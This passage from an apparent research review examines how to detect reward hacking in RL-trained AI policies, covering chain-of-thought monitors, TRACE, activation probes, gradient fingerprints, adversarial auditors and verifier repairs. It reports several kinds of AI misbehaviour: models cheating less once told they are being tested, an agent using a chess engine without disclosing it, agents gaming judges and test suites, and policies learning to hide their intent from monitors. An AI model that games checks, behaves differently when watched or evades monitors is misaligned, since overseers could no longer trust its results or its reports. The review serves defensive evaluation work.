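A low cheating rate may also mean that a model has become better at recognising tests. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice added one line to a task with a planted exploit, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from a real benchmark whose flaws nobody had planted. The work took a couple of days and covered very few tasks, and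 peralice calls the findings tentative. If they hold up, planted exploits will underestimate cheating most for the models that are best at spotting them.

Changing the wording of a task can have an even larger effect. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra is told that it is being evaluated on its ability to play chess and can access a strong chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what one can work out by one's own thinking, Astra did not use the program in any of five games. Astra may have sincerely counted its tools as part of its ability, in which case the first result reflected a misunderstanding. Its failure to disclose the program makes this explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

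Whether an agent cheats can also depend on what its teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated, including kinds of agents that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be far too low for the same agents in a team.

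### From a tendency to a particular success

Even a perfectly measured cheating rate only describes how often a policy takes a certain kind of exploit when one is available. If the policy in the running example takes a planted exploit in 1% of its runs, it does not follow that 99% of its 400 unaudited programs are correct, because the others may contain ordinary mistakes that the verifier missed or exploit a flaw that nobody thought to plant. Roth and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. A rate of 80% would not show that most of the 400 programs are wrong either, since those exercises may not contain such an exploit.

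A developer can estimate how much of a score depends on an exploit by running the same exercises with the exploit in place and again with it removed. If the verifier accepts 90% of the programs in the first run and 60% in the second, about 30 percentage points of the score depended on the exploit. The second run also shows what the policy can do without the exploit, which METR could not learn from the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. But the developer can only remove exploits that somebody has already found.

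## Monitoring how the policy reaches its answers

To find out whether a particular success was honest, some evaluators examine how the policy produced the output. Copying an answer and working it out are different processes even when the answer is the same, so they should leave different traces in the policy's written reasoning, internal activity or logs. (The log-based distance measures in the Wordle experiments compared only which actions two policies would take, not how they chose them.)

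A monitor can catch exploits that a correctness label misses. Suppose a flaw in a dataset puts the answer to each mathematics problem in its ID number, and the policy copies the answer from there. A reviewer who checks the answers will find them all correct, although the policy may be unable to solve any of the problems without the leak.

Labels also catch cases a monitor misses. ChatGPT's program for finding the elements two lists share contained an ordinary oversight, and the process behind it probably resembled the one behind a correct program. If training makes such oversights more common because the verifier accepts them, a monitor may find nothing unusual.

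### Success for the usual reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022 by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a robber will have tampered with the cameras. ARC proposes to collect cases in which the diamond really stayed, explain why the model predicts the picture in those cases, and then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. For a trained policy, this check would test whether a new success has the same cause as the successes people already trust.

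Monitoring how a policy reaches its answers differs from measuring distance from the audited region. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs, but ARC points out that a model can process an unusual input normally and an innocuous one abnormally. A policy that solves a new kind of problem with familiar skills should therefore raise no alarm, however strange its output looks. But if the policy has learned a new method, even a perfect detector would flag its genuine solutions too.

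ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that researchers need better ways to divide a network into mechanisms, because current tools identify active features but not the mechanisms that the network's weights implement.

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* sets out the simpler version of the task that experiments use. The detector gets the model and a set of trusted inputs, on which the model is assumed to behave normally. It may also get untrusted inputs, without labels showing which are anomalous. It then has to classify the untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous.

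*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for detecting measurement tampering, which means manipulating several measurements at once so that a bad outcome looks good. Each dataset has a trusted set of easy cases, in which every measurement matches the truth, and a harder untrusted set. The untrusted set includes "fake positives", cases in which all the measurements are favourable but the outcome is bad. A detector should give real positives higher scores than fake ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random real positive above a random fake one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

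One of the datasets closely resembles the running example. The measurements are test results, the trusted set contains only functions of up to four lines, and a fake positive is a longer function that passes its tests but is wrong. No technique performed nearly as well as a detector trained on the true labels, but the underlying model was small and had trouble even predicting the test results. On another dataset, of stories about AI systems with profit targets, some detectors trained on the trusted set did worse than guessing, so what they had learned from the easy cases was misleading on the hard ones.

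Later work used "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The detector in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) is fitted to the model's internal signals on Alice's easy questions, then measures how far the signals on a hard question differ from them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested a wide range of detectors. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

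Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a different method. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the model's loss on the new output and on trusted examples. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should affect both, so an output is suspect if its loss does not vary with the loss on the trusted examples. They tested language models with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, even in models built to disguise their internal activity.

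Backdoors may be an unusually easy target, though. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must use parts of the network that normal behaviour hardly depends on, or it would damage normal performance. An exploit learned during RLVR doesn't have to be separate from the policy's ordinary skills and may develop from them.

All these detectors also rely on the trusted successes being free of shortcuts. If the policy already used a shortcut that happened to give right answers on the easy problems, the detectors will classify the same shortcut as normal on the hard ones.

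### Reading the written reasoning

The simplest monitor is a second language model that reads the policy's chain of thought and looks for signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues introduced this method in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) and found that it worked better than monitors given only the outcome.

Monitoring a policy's written reasoning works best when the exploit requires reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained policies on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer. When the hint required some calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the policy had to write out the steps, and a monitor with 72 billion parameters could catch the exploit. When the hint gave the answer directly, the monitor usually failed. Larger monitors did better, but more capable policies were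 harder to catch, even though they were much smaller than the largest monitor.

An evaluator also needs to know how many cases a monitor misses, which means auditing the monitor as well as the verifier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did a small audit of this kind by running its cheating monitor on examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

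### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also developed a monitor, TRACE, that does not rely on what the reasoning says. It assumes that exploiting a flaw usually takes less work than solving the problem. TRACE cuts the policy's reasoning off at several points, forces an answer each time and records how often the verifier accepts it. A policy that copies a leaked answer can give it almost at once, however long its written reasoning is. An invented example shows the calculation:

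| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, copied answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Acceptance rate, worked-out answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.325 |

The area under the curve is the TRACE score. An answer counts as hacked if its score is above the average for the policy before training.

To label the answers, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the policy still succeeded. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. A perfect monitor scores 1. In mathematics, for a policy with 3 billion parameters, TRACE came close to 1, while the monitor that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In coding, where the prompt contained a full solution, TRACE scored about 0.6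 and the monitor that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1.

TRACE can also help find the flaw. The researchers grouped answers by score and asked a language model to compare the groups. The model correctly identified the leak in the problem IDs. Grouping answers by the reading monitor's verdicts did not reveal the leak.

The weakness of this approach is that a policy also needs less reasoning once it has mastered a kind of problem. It will give the right answer early and then write out reasoning it did not need. In these experiments, the score of a policy trained without leaks stayed low, but a more capable policy's score might not. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that needlessly long reasoning would raise the score, and suggest measuring this effect on problems known to be free of flaws. They also found that policies relied less on their reasoning on multiple-choice questions,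 where guessing is easy.

### Probes on internal activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier whose input is a model's internal activity. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activity as a small number of active features, and trained a linear probe on those features to tell the two copies apart. Their monitor averages the probe's estimates over an answer's tokens and the model's last four layers, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

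The researchers then tested the monitor on copies it had not seen, whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples. With GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers as the reference, the monitor's F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across three model families. An advantage of this monitor is that it can raise an alarm while the model is still writing.

These scores are hard to interpret because F1 depends on how common hacking is. If 80% of the answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89. The classifier learned to distinguish two models rather than honest and dishonest answers from the same model, so it may partly detect differences in style. It also needed examples of hacking to train on, which an evaluator doesn't have for a flaw nobody has found.

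### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that doesn't need such examples in advance. Like the self-internalisation gap, it starts from the probability that the policy assigns to an answer. It computes the gradient, the direction in which training would change the weights to make that answer and its reasoning more probable. The researchers expect copied answers to require different weight changes from worked-out ones, even if the text looks similar.

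A full gradient is too large to store for every answer, so the GRIFT method uses only the five layers that transform the model's internal representation the most. It adds a small set of trainable weights to these layers, computes the gradient for those weights alone and compresses it into a short vector called the fingerprint. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the fingerprints into two groups. An expert inspects the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group and decides which group contains the hacks. In the experiments, strong language models filled the expert's role. Each answer's score depends on how close its fingerprint is to the two centres.

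GRIFT achieved an F1 of about 0.8 on both multiple-choice logic problems and code. TRACE scored about 0.6 on both, and the reading monitor scored about 0.4 on the logic problems and 0.1 on code. In mathematics, GRIFT detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, before it had become common. But its accuracy fell once more than 90% of the answers were hacks, because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. A policy that never hacks would presumably cause a similar problem, since the algorithm would still divide its answers into two groups and the expert would have to recognise that both were honest.

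Wang, Pham and colleagues also used the monitor to repair a policy. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, collected answers that the verifier accepted, discarded those that GRIFT rated as likely hacks and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. In mathematics, this raised the policy's accuracy without the leak from 30.5% to 37.1%. Accuracy reached 35.0% when they selected answers with TRACE and 32.0% when they selected them at random. A policy trained without any leaks reached 48.4%, and one trained with leaks throughout ended at 5.7%. Of the answers kept using GRIFT, 88% passed the test with a wrong hint. The policy was also fine-tuned on the other 12%, which were probably hacks.

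### Training an auditor against a hacker

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate the examples of hacking automatically. The verifier is a reward model, a network trained on human preferences. One policy, the Hacker, learns to get high rewards from it without being caught, while a classifier, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activity, not the policy's, so the method doesn't carry over directly to a test suite, which has no such activity.

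The researchers compared 500 good answers with 500 exploits that had similarly high rewards, averaging 0.91 and 0.89 respectively. The Auditor estimated the probability that an answer was genuine at 0.89 on average for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits, so the reward model's internal activity contained information that its score did not.

In a second stage, the trained Auditor reduces the rewards of a new policy:

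reduced reward = reward × (probability that the answer is genuine)^*γ*

With *γ* = 2 and the average values above, a good answer gets a reward of 0.91 × 0.89² = 0.72, while an exploit gets 0.89 × 0.21² = 0.04. On coding tasks, ordinary training raised the share of answers that gamed the tests from 3.8% to 56.9% in one 8-billion-parameter model. With the Auditor, the share was 18.4%, and the model solved slightly more problems on hidden tests (38.4% against 37.1%).

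The Auditor is much less useful against exploits unlike those it trained on. Auditors that had learned to detect flattery or padded answers had AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.58 on gamed code. Hacking spread to other kinds of exploits more easily than detection did. A Hacker trained only to game code became more sycophantic: when users were wrong, it gave in to them 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%.

### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

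A developer can use a monitor in training either to lower the reward of flagged answers or to screen them out, so that the policy doesn't learn from them at all. One benchmark compared these options by training Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems. The setup had the same flaw that Li and colleagues used in their audits, which let a program define its own run_tests function to replace the real tests. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this flaw in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps without a monitor, about 79% of its answers to new problems were hacks.

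| Monitor | Flagged answers penalised | Flagged answers screened out |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | About 0% hacks | 0.9% hacks |
| Probe on internal activations | No run learned to hack | One run learned to hack |
| Language-model judge | No run above 20% hacks | Two of three runs learned to hack |

Penalties were more reliable than screening, which removes the hacks that the monitor catches but doesn't discourage related behaviour. Even with true labels, the screened policies increasingly tried to replace the tests in programs that were otherwise correct. At equal monitor accuracy, screening reduced programming ability by about two percentage points less than penalties did, because a false alarm removes a legitimate solution instead of penalizing it.

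The accuracy of a monitor did not fully predict its effect. The probe was right about 80% of the time during training and prevented hacking in every penalty run. With true labels deliberately corrupted to 90% accuracy, one penalty run still learned to hack. As in Li and colleagues' audits, treating a caught hack like an ordinary failure can be too weak a penalty. An accepted program earned 3.5 and a failed or caught one 0.5, so if the monitor catches 90% of hacks, the average reward for hacking is

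0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is still more than an honest failure earns. With the reflected penalty of −2.5, the average would be −1.9, and hacking would pay less than failing as long as the monitor caught more than half of the hacks. But a larger penalty also does more harm to honest solutions that the monitor flags by mistake.

### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

This arithmetic holds only if the monitor keeps catching the same share of hacks. But once a monitor influences the reward, the policy trains against both the verifier and the monitor, and hacks that pass both get the most reward.

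Suppose a policy has an obvious version and a subtle version of an exploit. The monitor catches the obvious version 90% of the time and the subtle one 10% of the time. If the obvious version makes up 95% of the hacks, the monitor catches 86% of all hacks. With the reflected penalty, the obvious version earns an average of −1.9 and the subtle one +2.9, so training suppresses the obvious version and reinforces the subtle one. If only the subtle version survives, the monitor catches 10% of hacks. A developer who looks only at the number of flags could easily conclude that the problem has almost gone away.

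Baker and colleagues found that under strong pressure from a monitor of their written reasoning, models learned to keep hacking while hiding their intent. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores would similarly produce hacks that succeed only after the full reasoning. Monitors of internal activity can also be evaded, because inputs can be designed to trigger harmful behaviour while the activity looks normal.

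The LeetCode benchmark offers weaker evidence. In the runs where the policy learned to hack, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of these runs, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the language-model judge was often wrong. There were too few such runs to show that the policies had learned to evade the monitors. The successful penalty runs also show that evasion is not inevitable, at least in short training runs with a small model.

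Beigi and colleagues answer the objection by training the Auditor against a policy, the Hacker, that is already trying to evade it. They then freeze the Auditor, assuming that ordinary training will put less pressure on it than the Hacker did. This assumption is plausible for the kinds of exploit the Hacker found, but the Auditor's poor transfer to gamed code suggests it may not hold for others.

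A more cautious approach is to keep some monitors out of training and use them only for evaluation. Training then doesn't directly reward the policy for evading them, and a gap between the training monitor's results and a reserved monitor's is a warning sign, much like a gap between two verifiers. The developer can't use the reserved monitors to prevent hacking during training, but has a better chance of noticing it.

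The separation is also easy to weaken. If a developer trains 20 policies and releases the one that the reserved monitor flags least, that monitor has influenced the result, although far less than if it had supplied millions of rewards during training. A reserved monitor that works much like the training monitor may also miss the same problems, as the model judges in Zhou's experiments did.

Monitoring may also become harder as AI systems improve. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report on how well current oversight would withstand such advances and what could weaken it, drawing on 25 expert interviews. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and reports that such techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning.

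## Looking for the flaw in the verifier itself

While a monitor looks for signs of exploitation in the policy, some evaluators start with the verifier, because a policy can only exploit a verifier that has a flaw. They find the flaw, repair it and score the same outputs again. Genuine solutions should keep their score, and outputs that depended on the flaw should lose it.

The old and repaired versions of a verifier differ only in the repair, so if the verifier is deterministic, the repair must account for every verdict that changes. A disagreement between two separately built verifiers is harder to interpret because it can have many causes.

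In the running example, suppose that 120 of the 400 programs of the new kind are wrong. The evaluator notices that no test uses an empty list and adds several that do. The new tests reject 90 of the wrong programs, but one test is faulty, so they also reject 10 correct ones. The verifier now accepts 300 programs, 30 of them wrong, so the hacked share has fallen from 30% to 10%. But the evaluator sees only that 100 programs lost their score. That count leaves out the 30 wrong programs with other defects and includes the 10 correct ones. Labelling some of the 100 rejected programs would expose the faulty test, and labelling a random sample of the other 300 would show how many errors remain.

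### How an agent overwhelmed the Gaia2 judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of this kind. Gaia2 is a benchmark of 1,120 tasks in which an agent uses the apps on a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with the correct actions that human annotators wrote down. A program checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges free text.

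The researchers also used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. In search tasks, the only action that counts is the final message containing the answer, so the reward depended heavily on the model judge. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex strings of code. In one task, it had to find the contact with whom the user had the most scheduled events. The judge accepted a message in which the agent announced a result and then wrote a long string of template commands, but never named anyone.

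Froger and colleagues then added a check of the message's style that applies to every task, and the hacking stopped in follow-up training runs. New runs show whether the policy can find another way past the repaired verifier, which the old messages can't show because the policy produced them while training against the old version. Rescoring the old messages would have shown how many of the agent's earlier successes depended on the flaw, because a message that simply names the right contact should pass both versions.

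The researchers also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 runs. It agreed with the labels on 98% of them, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A language model judging whole runs by itself agreed on only 72%, and 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. But the 450 runs came from agents built on various models, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the verifier would be on a policy trained to satisfy it.

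### Searching before training begins

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program many generated inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. To fuzz a verifier, a developer generates wrong outputs and checks whether it accepts any. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies this method before training, when the developer can still fix a flaw without having to undo what a policy has learned from it. Froger and colleagues ran similar tests, in which they altered correct sequences of actions in ways that should either preserve or spoil their correctness, then checked whether the verdicts changed accordingly. They note that such tests catch only the failures that somebody anticipated.

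An auditor can also miss a flaw by looking only at the overall error rate. Gupta and Joshi's mathematics checker accepts answers that are off by one only when the reference answer is 10,000 or more, as a rule allowing a relative error of 0.01% would. Suppose an auditor tries 1,000 answers that are all off by one, and only 20 of the reference answers are 10,000 or more. The checker wrongly accepts 2% of the answers overall, which may seem tolerable, but it accepts none of those with references below 10,000 and all of the rest.

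Auditors can avoid this by reporting error rates separately for each category of answer, such as integers, fractions, expressions and quantities with units. But few people would think to separate integers above 10,000 from those below it unless they already suspected a problem with the tolerance.

### When a more accurate verifier is easier to exploit

Replacing the whole verifier with a more accurate one can backfire. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a case in mathematics in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a two-stage verifier. A program first compared each answer with the reference, and a small language model then rechecked the answers that the program had rejected.

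The researchers fine-tuned the small model to judge answers better. Among the answers it had to reconsider, it then recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of those it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 training iterations with the improved model, the policy's reward jumped far above the score that GPT-4o gave the same policy. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. Its accuracy on benchmarks fell and the training collapsed. With the original, less accurate model as verifier, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score.

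Huang and colleagues then attacked several verifiers with 13 kinds of deceptive answer to about 470 problems. Fine-tuning had made their verifier more vulnerable to five of the six kinds they highlight. For example, it accepted 35% of answers that opened with a phrase such as an assurance that the answer was correct, up from 21.7%. It accepted less of the sixth kind, gibberish (10.6%, down from 20.8%), but gibberish was one of the two exploits that the policy had found. A developer who tested only gibberish would have chosen the fine-tuned verifier over the original, even though it was the one that failed. Its lower acceptance rate did not protect it because a policy in training needs only one kind of gibberish that works.

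Accuracy and resistance to attack don't always conflict. xVerify-3B, a model that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, was more accurate than Huang and colleagues' verifier and accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in any of the six highlighted attacks. Developers need to measure both because they can't infer one from the other.

### Repairing coding tasks

A coding environment has a separate test suite for each task, so it can contain hundreds of different flaws. Rajan searched for them by asking a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write wrong bug fixes that would still pass the tests. The search covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. The model succeeded on 9 tasks in its first attempt and on 5 more in two further rounds, in which it could learn from its failures, for a total of 14 of the 49 tasks (about 28.5%).

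Rajan also compared the 14 flawed tasks with the rest across 134 public submissions to the benchmark. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, the submitted models passed the tests 14 percentage points more often on the flawed ones. We would expect such a gap if weak tests had let wrong fixes through. However, all 14 tasks came from two software projects, and something else about those projects may have made their tasks easier.

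Repairing the tests proved harder than finding their flaws. For 11 tasks with low quality scores, a language model wrote additional tests to block the wrong fixes, and a second model, asked to judge whether the new tests would work, approved the repairs for 10 of the 11. But when Rajan ran the new tests on the trusted fix for each bug, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%) rejected it. One of them required a function to decode special characters, when the function's purpose is to encode them. Removing the 65 tests left only 3 of the 11 repairs.

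Rajan therefore added a gate that discards any test the trusted fix fails, and had the model try again. This brought the number of repaired tasks to 9. The gate guarantees only that the new tests accept one correct solution, so they might still reject others. Rajan also still relied on a model to judge whether the tests would block the wrong fixes. Developers could settle this by running the tests on those fixes too.

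### Auditing throughout a training run

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger search in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. They had audited the environments before training, but many flaws became apparent only once the agents were trying to maximise their reward. So the researchers examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. By the end they had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

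In each round, the researchers ran automatic searches for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files or downloading code from the internet. They also checked whether many sessions had exactly the same score, and rebuilt the outputs of the three best sessions in each environment to see what they did. They confirmed every finding in the original logs before changing anything.

Identical scores often came from constant answers. In an environment where agents had to write a graphics driver, 93% of the visible test cases of one type contained invalid code that the driver was supposed to reject. A driver that rejected everything earned about 80% of each of the top three scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best honest driver scored 0.37. One remedy is to replace the share of correct verdicts with Youden's *J*:

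*J* = (share of valid cases accepted) + (share of invalid cases rejected) − 1

A driver that rejects everything is right on 93% of the cases, but its *J* is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A driver that accepts everything also gets 0, and a perfect driver gets 1.

In another environment, agents had to build a C compiler and could see the test programs in advance. To catch solutions that only stored the right outputs, the verifier also ran copies of the programs with new names and different spacing, much like the renaming test for the train puzzles. One agent ran an existing compiler on all the programs and stored the results in a table, indexed by each program with its names and spacing removed. All 518 altered programs matched entries in the table, and the solution scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best genuine compiler.

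Zarov and colleagues then made larger changes to the programs, such as writing constants differently and adding unnecessary brackets. The same table now failed on 98.6% of the programs. Such changes should not affect a working compiler, so the repaired verifier clearly distinguishes the table from a working compiler. But another agent might build a table that also ignores brackets, and Zarov and colleagues conclude that the complete fix is to generate new programs for every build.

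Agents often replaced a blocked exploit with another. Several environments used real code repositories whose history contained the correct fix. After the researchers removed the history from one environment, agents in 24 of the next audit's 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the rest scored 0.05. A developer who saw that agents no longer read the history could easily have mistaken the remaining high scores for real success.

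### Predicting the damage a flaw will do

Some verifier flaws matter more than others once training begins, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measures the differences on a task where the correct reward can be computed exactly. The policy has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and there are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to work out every minimal set of features that is sufficient for each decision. This program, called the *oracle*, scores an explanation by whether it cites the features that mattered and leaves out those that did not.

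The researchers built seven verifiers, each with one defect, and examined them before any training. Their main measure, *selection error*, is the chance that a verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high on average (*optimistic*) or too low (*pessimistic*). Then they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each verifier while the oracle scored every answer. The model's true score before training was 0.73.

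| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | 0 | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.21 | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Cannot distinguish related features | 0.03 | 0.84 and 0.81 |
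| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.09 | 0.87 |

(Two scores come from two runs. The language model's selection error comes from a separate set of rules.)

The verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision gives full marks to explanations padded with irrelevant features. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. If those three were the only relevant features, the oracle would score the explanation 0.55, because its measure balances the share of citations that are relevant (3/8) against the share of necessary features cited (all of them). On new problems, the policy's score from the flawed verifier rose to 0.94 while its true score fell.

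The verifier that checked only the decision soon accepted every answer, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The verifier that lacked an access rule often gave scores that were far too low, but it still ranked explanations well, and the policy improved about as much as with the oracle. The researchers had informally expected the policy to hack the language model, which scored answers too generously at the start. The audit, which found a small selection error and a slightly pessimistic gap, had correctly predicted that it would not.

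Across the first set of runs, the loss of true score compared with training on the oracle was roughly

loss ≈ *β* × *s* × *u*

where *s* is the selection error and *u* is the fraction of training steps with any learning signal. The coefficient *β* was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With *s* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.6, an optimistic verifier would cost about 0.22 and a pessimistic one about 0.09. The researchers fitted this formula after the runs had finished, and when they repeated the experiment with different software, the coefficients fell to 0.57 and 0.18. Optimistic verifiers remained the more harmful kind, and training with the sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, clearly so in seven.

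Developers without an oracle can estimate selection error by writing pairs of outputs in which one is obviously better, but the estimate depends on which pairs they think of. If nobody had included a padded explanation, the sufficiency check would probably have looked much safer than it was.

### Machine-checked proof

Proof checkers have far fewer flaws of this kind, because they apply a small, fixed set of logical rules. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked, generally by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. If the checker works correctly, it doesn't matter how strange the proof is or how the policy found it.

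The hardest test of this approach came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The certification rests on four criteria from Xena's guide to interpreting such proofs, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): the formal statement must be right, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid.

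These criteria address all three sources of false success. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, so a misjudgement by any one of them matters much less. They worked from an exported file containing only the raw proof, so malicious code in the original could not interfere with them. People had to examine the statement itself to rule out an omission.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists further checks. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom. The Mathlib files were also byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, so nobody had changed a definition in them. In one of their training environments, Zarov and colleagues found that the proof checker recorded the type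 of each definition but not its content, so an agent could have changed what the theorem meant and then proved the easier version.

Even proof checkers have bugs. Lean accepts a proof only if its *kernel*, a small trusted program, approves every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in the kernel and in other Lean checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Users had long relied on running several checkers, in the hope that they would not share a bug. Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can never accept a false theorem. It was one of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

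Even with a perfect checker, there remains the gap that Gupta and Joshi point out between the formal statement and the intended problem. In Lean, for instance, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An AI could therefore prove that some natural numbers *x* and *y* satisfy *x* < *y* and *x* − *y* = 0. The proof would be valid, but someone who read the statement as ordinary arithmetic would think the AI had proved something false.

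For the Riemann hypothesis, the danger would be a statement that is too weak. The hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. A statement that covered only the zeros computers have already checked would be far easier to prove. A statement that is too strong is less dangerous because it would probably be false, and a sound checker would never accept a proof of it if it is false.

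The main statement is unusually trustworthy because Loeffler and Stoll published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* in July 2025, long before the proof existed. Experts in number theory and in Lean have examined it closely, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that three further statements, about related functions, came with the proof, so readers have more reason to examine those. In two of them, replacing one "less than" sign with "less than or equal to" would make the statement false, because it would then include genuine zeros that lie off the line.

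Many AI-written proofs have not had this much scrutiny. Xena notes that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code, and that nobody has yet systematically run the necessary tests on that code.

### What a search can miss and a repair can break

The guarantee behind con-leche is possible because logicians can define exactly what counts as a valid proof. Nobody has such a definition of a good bug fix or a helpful medical answer. Without one, a search can find flaws in a verifier but can't prove that there are none. The first round of Rajan's search missed 5 of the 14 flawed tasks, and a fourth round might have found more.

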